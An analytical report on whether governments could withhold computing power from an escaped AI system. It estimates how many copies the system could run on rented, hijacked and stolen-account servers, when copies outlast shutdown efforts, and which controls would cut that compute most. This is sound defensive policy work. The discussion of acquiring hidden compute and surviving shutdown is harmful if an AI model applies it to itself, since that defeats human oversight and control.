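Only servers with eight good GPUs can run fast copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples. In the low case, the system would have eight rented servers, six hijacked ones and one on a stolen account, enough for 15 copies. In the high case, it would have 625 rented servers, 400 hijacked ones and 55 on stolen accounts, enough for 1,080 copies. Home computers might add about 25 copies to the high case, each producing about one token per second in a single conversation.

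Each copy can do several jobs at once. A server would have about 124 gigabytes left after the weights and software, enough for 17 conversations of 8,000 tokens at 7 gigabytes each. The low total would support about 250 simultaneous conversations and the high total about 18,000. AI agents often work with much longer texts, which would reduce both numbers, but even at the low total the copies could do the work of a small company.

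Rentals account for nearly three-fifths of the difference between 15 copies and 1,080, so the number of copies depends most on how many servers people would rent to the system. It also depends heavily on the model's size. A model with ten trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take up 5,000 gigabytes, or about ten servers with some memory left over for running it. The high total could hold about 100 copies of this model, and the low total one at most.

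Splitting a copy among ten servers would not be very difficult if they were in one data center. If each server passes 32,768 one-byte numbers to the next for each token, a link of one gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. The scattered machines in the low case would have much slower links, so their one copy might barely work.

### A pretraining run

The dense trillion-parameter run takes about 42 million GPU-hours, and the leading developers may well be doing larger runs by now. The low total of 133 H100s could not start this run, because standard training needs the memory of 200. Even with enough memory, 133 H100s would take 36 years to finish it.

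The high total of 10,070 H100-equivalents would need about six months if they all worked as a single cluster, which they could not do. With the method behind Covenant-72B, each node would need 200 closely connected H100s, and only the rented GPUs are likely to come in such blocks. Five thousand of them would make 25 nodes, which would take almost a year at full efficiency, or 1.8 years with the efficiency loss that Epoch AI expects from low-communication training across that many nodes. By then, the leading developers' training runs will be about 13 times larger if they keep growing 4.1-fold a year.

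The 1.8-year estimate assumes that the GPUs sustain 40 percent of their rated speed. The GPUs that trained Covenant-72B apparently sustained about an eighth of theirs, and at that rate the run would take almost six years. At 40 percent, the 25 nodes could train the sparse version in about a month. But the leading developers can use sparse designs too, and they can use the compute they save to train a bigger model.

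The most important assumption for both pretraining and post-training is that the system can rent connected blocks of 200 GPUs at all. Post-training takes far less work. Training the model on 10 billion more tokens would take one block four or five days and cost about $58,000. A system that could afford a few servers for a month could afford that, so one careless seller might be enough for post-training.

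All these answers also depend on every large owner joining the coalition. Chinese companies had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a hundred times the high total. Together, those chips could do the dense run in under two days. A single government hosting the system could give it far more compute than all the marketplaces, botnets and stolen accounts in the table combined.

### Whether a dispersed system has an off-switch

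Kryś and colleagues warn that dispersed computing could make a dangerous AI impossible to shut down. A true peer-to-peer network might have no point where a government could intervene, because its machines would assign each other work, verify it with cryptographic proofs and replace any machine that failed, without a central server. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model impossible to shut down, because a government can still intervene at the large clusters that run it at scale.

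They present this as a possibility. When they wrote, no training network was fully decentralized, and Covenant-72B later depended on Cloudflare and on the few people in charge of Bittensor. A future network might remove those dependencies, but its machines would still belong to someone, sit in buildings and need electricity. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects invent.

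The off-switch argument is stronger for running a model than for training one. Fifteen servers that each hold a complete copy do not need to communicate, so a coalition cannot stop them by breaking up a network. It has to find every server, and a copy running on one it misses can look for more servers.

Some people who worry about AI systems copying themselves compare them to a virus that survives as long as one host remains. The comparison also suggests how a coalition could win without finding every copy at once. Suppose each copy obtains r new servers a day and a server lasts L days before someone shuts it down. The number of copies grows if:

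r × L > 1

To replace itself, each copy has to find another server before it loses its own, which could give it seven months or only three days, depending on how long servers last. A coalition that shortens this lifetime, L, enough will make the population shrink, even if it never has a complete list of the servers.

Shutting down every running copy would still leave the weights, which fit on an ordinary disk drive. Someone could load them again years later, so the coalition would have to keep refusing the system for as long as it remained dangerous.

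### Mueller's case against governing computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that the idea of governing AI is confused. He says "AI" is a loose name for many applications of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. A government can't control the applications without controlling most of that system, and no state has authority over all of it. He argues that attempts at such control would restrict free expression and competition and concentrate power in ways that could backfire on the people proposing them.

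In the abstract of a later version, which The Living Library reproduces in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller says more bluntly that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would prefer rules for particular uses of machine learning.

The Internet Governance Project, with which Mueller works, makes a related case against an international pause in AI development in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). It argues that rival governments would not trust each other enough to stop or let foreigners inspect their computers, that each would have a reason to cheat, and that nobody could force a large country to comply. It also argues that a working pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

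Other researchers think computing is unusually easy to govern. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, too many to buy or use unnoticed, and a government can keep chips from particular people because they are physical goods. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a similar view from researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They say only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a leading model, even if the training is spread over several sites. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts.

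These replies are convincing about pretraining, but running a copy of an existing model takes one server, which is much easier to overlook. Transformer also makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which might not need the large sites that are easy to monitor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls Mueller's position the strongest skeptical one in the literature and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

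Withholding is a narrower aim than the ones Mueller attacks. A coalition would only have to refuse compute to one system, not decide what counts as AI or regulate everyone who uses it. This is fairly practical at large scale because chips are concentrated among a few owners. Mueller's objection becomes much more serious if the coalition wants to deny the system its last few servers. That could mean inspecting universities, small businesses and perhaps homes, which comes close to the control he describes.

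Governments would also have less reason to cheat than during a pause, because they would be turning away a system that may threaten them too, rather than giving up their own progress. But a government might want to capture and use the system, or might suspect the coalition of exaggerating the danger to keep a rival's technology off the market.

### Could anyone stop the trade in eight-GPU servers?

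AI safety researchers have argued online about how hard it would be to cut off an AI system that had escaped and could keep itself running. One side thinks payment is its weak point. The system might steal money easily, but if it spent millions of dollars on computing, the police would have many chances to notice it, as they do with a large criminal organization. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to find. A world that could agree to slow AI development could presumably also agree to restrict the system's access to GPUs.

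Their opponents reply that the coalition would have to stop people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s, and that many sellers barely check who their customers are. One participant had rented three such servers the week before without an identity check. The system could also find people willing to act for it, and some countries might keep looser rules to attract business. If it ran on many separate groups of machines, finding one might not lead investigators to the rest.

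The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The researcher who defended this position at greatest length claimed only that systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely. The same researcher did not expect escaped systems to get 5 percent of the world's GPUs, and thought their prospects would worsen as owners handled newer chips more carefully.

Optimists also argued from the 2026 GPU shortage that a rogue system could hardly get such scarce and expensive compute without being noticed. The usual reply is that scarcity raises the price, and anyone with the money can pay it. Many sellers will take the market price without asking who the buyer is or what the compute is for.

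That reply seems right for eight servers but doubtful for 625. Eight H100 servers cost about $128,000 a month, which is an ordinary bill for a small company, and the US rule of November 2026 does not apply to customers of that size. The 625 servers in the high case, with 5,000 GPUs, would cost at least $10 million a month, in a market that favors known customers.

A coalition's determination also matters. If governments treated an escaped AI as one more kind of cybercrime, they probably wouldn't disconnect thousands of suspicious servers, and the high figures would be more realistic. After a serious attack, they might accept much more disruption.

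### What falling costs do

AI is becoming cheaper so quickly that a fixed amount of outside compute will be much more useful in a year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work that found a decline of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

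With a 13-fold gain, the 133 H100-equivalents in the low total would do next year what about 1,700 can do today. With a 5-fold gain, they would match 665. Both gains are probably too high for a cut-off system because they are inferred from prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Neither of those makes an existing GPU more productive. If better methods supplied a threefold gain, the low total would match about 400.

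Much of the improvement also comes from new models. A system running its own weights could use better software, but to get the full benefit it would have to train a successor or give work to newer open models, which might not share its aims.

The coalition gains from the same improvements, and its stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while the system's compute stayed at the high total, the system's share of the world's AI compute would fall from a two-thousandth to a six-thousandth.

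Whether this makes the system more or less dangerous depends on what it is trying to do. The coalition's growing advantage should help defenders who are actively working to stop the system, for example from breaking into a well-protected network. But some harmful tasks do not get harder as that advantage grows. If deceiving a particular person takes a certain level of ability, a system that reaches that level can do it however many chips Google has.

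A little evidence suggests that defenses have kept up so far. Epoch AI polled US adults with Ipsos in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model. Three months is a short time, though, and the polls covered ordinary incidents rather than attacks by an AI acting alone.

Falling costs also limit how long withholding can protect anyone from a given level of AI ability, since models that run on gaming cards may reach that level within about a year. Withholding would mostly give the coalition time to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defenses.

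### Surviving is easier than competing

To stay as capable as the leading models, an escaped system would have to improve at their developers' pace with a tiny fraction of their computing power. Renting about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the high estimate of the total, would cost $240 million a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate more than 160 times as high.

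Some researchers therefore regard escaped systems as a minor threat compared with misaligned models inside AI companies. Those models would run on the companies' own chips and might do sensitive work such as AI research without having to hide. This is a strong argument against expecting an escaped system to overtake everyone else, at least while AI development continues at its present speed. If the leading developers paused, the system would have more time to catch up. One participant in the online debate guessed that escaped powerful AI systems would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20 percent less likely to succeed.

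Survival requires much less. One rented server costs about $192,000 a year, and a copy of a system running on it could still commit fraud, search for weaknesses in software or help people do harm. Researchers who proposed governing AI through computing power acknowledge this gap. insideHPC's *AI Governance Proposal* (2024) quotes them as saying that small-scale uses of compute, such as specialized military AI, "could pose major risks" and probably call for other measures.

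Withholding would therefore work well against a system that had to grow rapidly to be dangerous, such as one whose plans required a hundred thousand copies or a much larger successor. If a system could cause a catastrophe with 15 copies in a few weeks, withholding would work badly, and the coalition would have to rely on protecting whatever the system might attack.

### Which measures would shrink outside compute most for their cost

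Ansari compares 20 ways of governing AI hardware and rates how ready each one is. The table lists five that could support withholding. The last two columns combine Ansari's assessment with the sizes of the sources above.

| Measure | Readiness, according to Ansari | What it would mainly reduce | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | in use | stolen accounts and hijacked cloud servers | some innocent customers lose service |
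| Identity checks on rentals | near-term | rented GPUs | less privacy, some delay |
| A registry of AI chips | near-term | servers whose owners nobody has identified | owners reveal what they hold |
| Checks on chips' location | near-term if done in software | smuggled and secretly moved chips | owners reveal where their chips are |
| Off-switches built into chips | needs research | new chips anywhere | owners depend on whoever controls the switch |

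Identity checks would probably achieve the most for their cost, because rentals make up about half of the total in the high case. If checks cut rentals from 5,000 GPUs to 64, the number of copies would fall from 1,080 to 463. If cloud companies and owners also found hijacked servers within three days, the number of copies would fall to 69. Most of those would run on a stolen account, which a spending cap could limit.

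Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for a single company, but a customer refused by one seller can try another, or split an order among several. Sellers would have to share information about refused customers, and resellers would have to find out who their customers were. A false identity or a willing helper could still defeat the check, so expecting the checks to reduce rentals all the way to 64 GPUs may be too hopeful.

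The checks would fall mainly on small customers. A rule with no minimum size would make students, hobbyists and small firms identify themselves, although they do very little of the computing. Some of them, such as dissidents who do not want a government to know what they are working on, would have good reasons to object.

This conflicts with the usual advice on governing compute fairly. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists five safeguards from the 2024 proposal, one of which is to exempt small-scale AI computing. That makes sense for rules about training large models, but withholding has to cover even a single server. One compromise would be to check only customers who rent enough connected GPU memory to hold a large model, about 500 gigabytes in these examples. This would exempt people renting one or two cards, though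 a system could still combine several small rentals to run a slow copy.

A chip registry would help with servers that are not for rent. At present, a coalition would not know whom to ask about many of the nearly 6 million H100-equivalents that the five largest owners do not hold. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023, according to Ansari, so recording new chips at the factory looks feasible. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, a registry of only new chips would cover two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. But it would not show what the chips were being used for, and a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the list of owners.

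Location checks are cheap. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks would mostly help find smuggled chips, and wouldn't help with a hijacked server that was still where its owner had put it.

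Off-switches inside chips would be far more powerful, but they would arrive too late for an emergency in the next few years. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Other countries would also object to hardware that a foreign government could disable. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might reassure them, though nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

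Measures for catching large training runs would not help much with single servers. Ansari notes that training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly 27 times what the GPUs in one eight-H100 server use at full power. Software that identifies AI training from a computer's behavior has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. A cut-off system could also do a lot of damage without training anything.

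Lawful users would lose less privacy if sellers kept the identity records and disclosed them only in a declared emergency, with a court's approval. But in an emergency, the coalition would have to collect records from hundreds of small companies while the system was looking for its next server.
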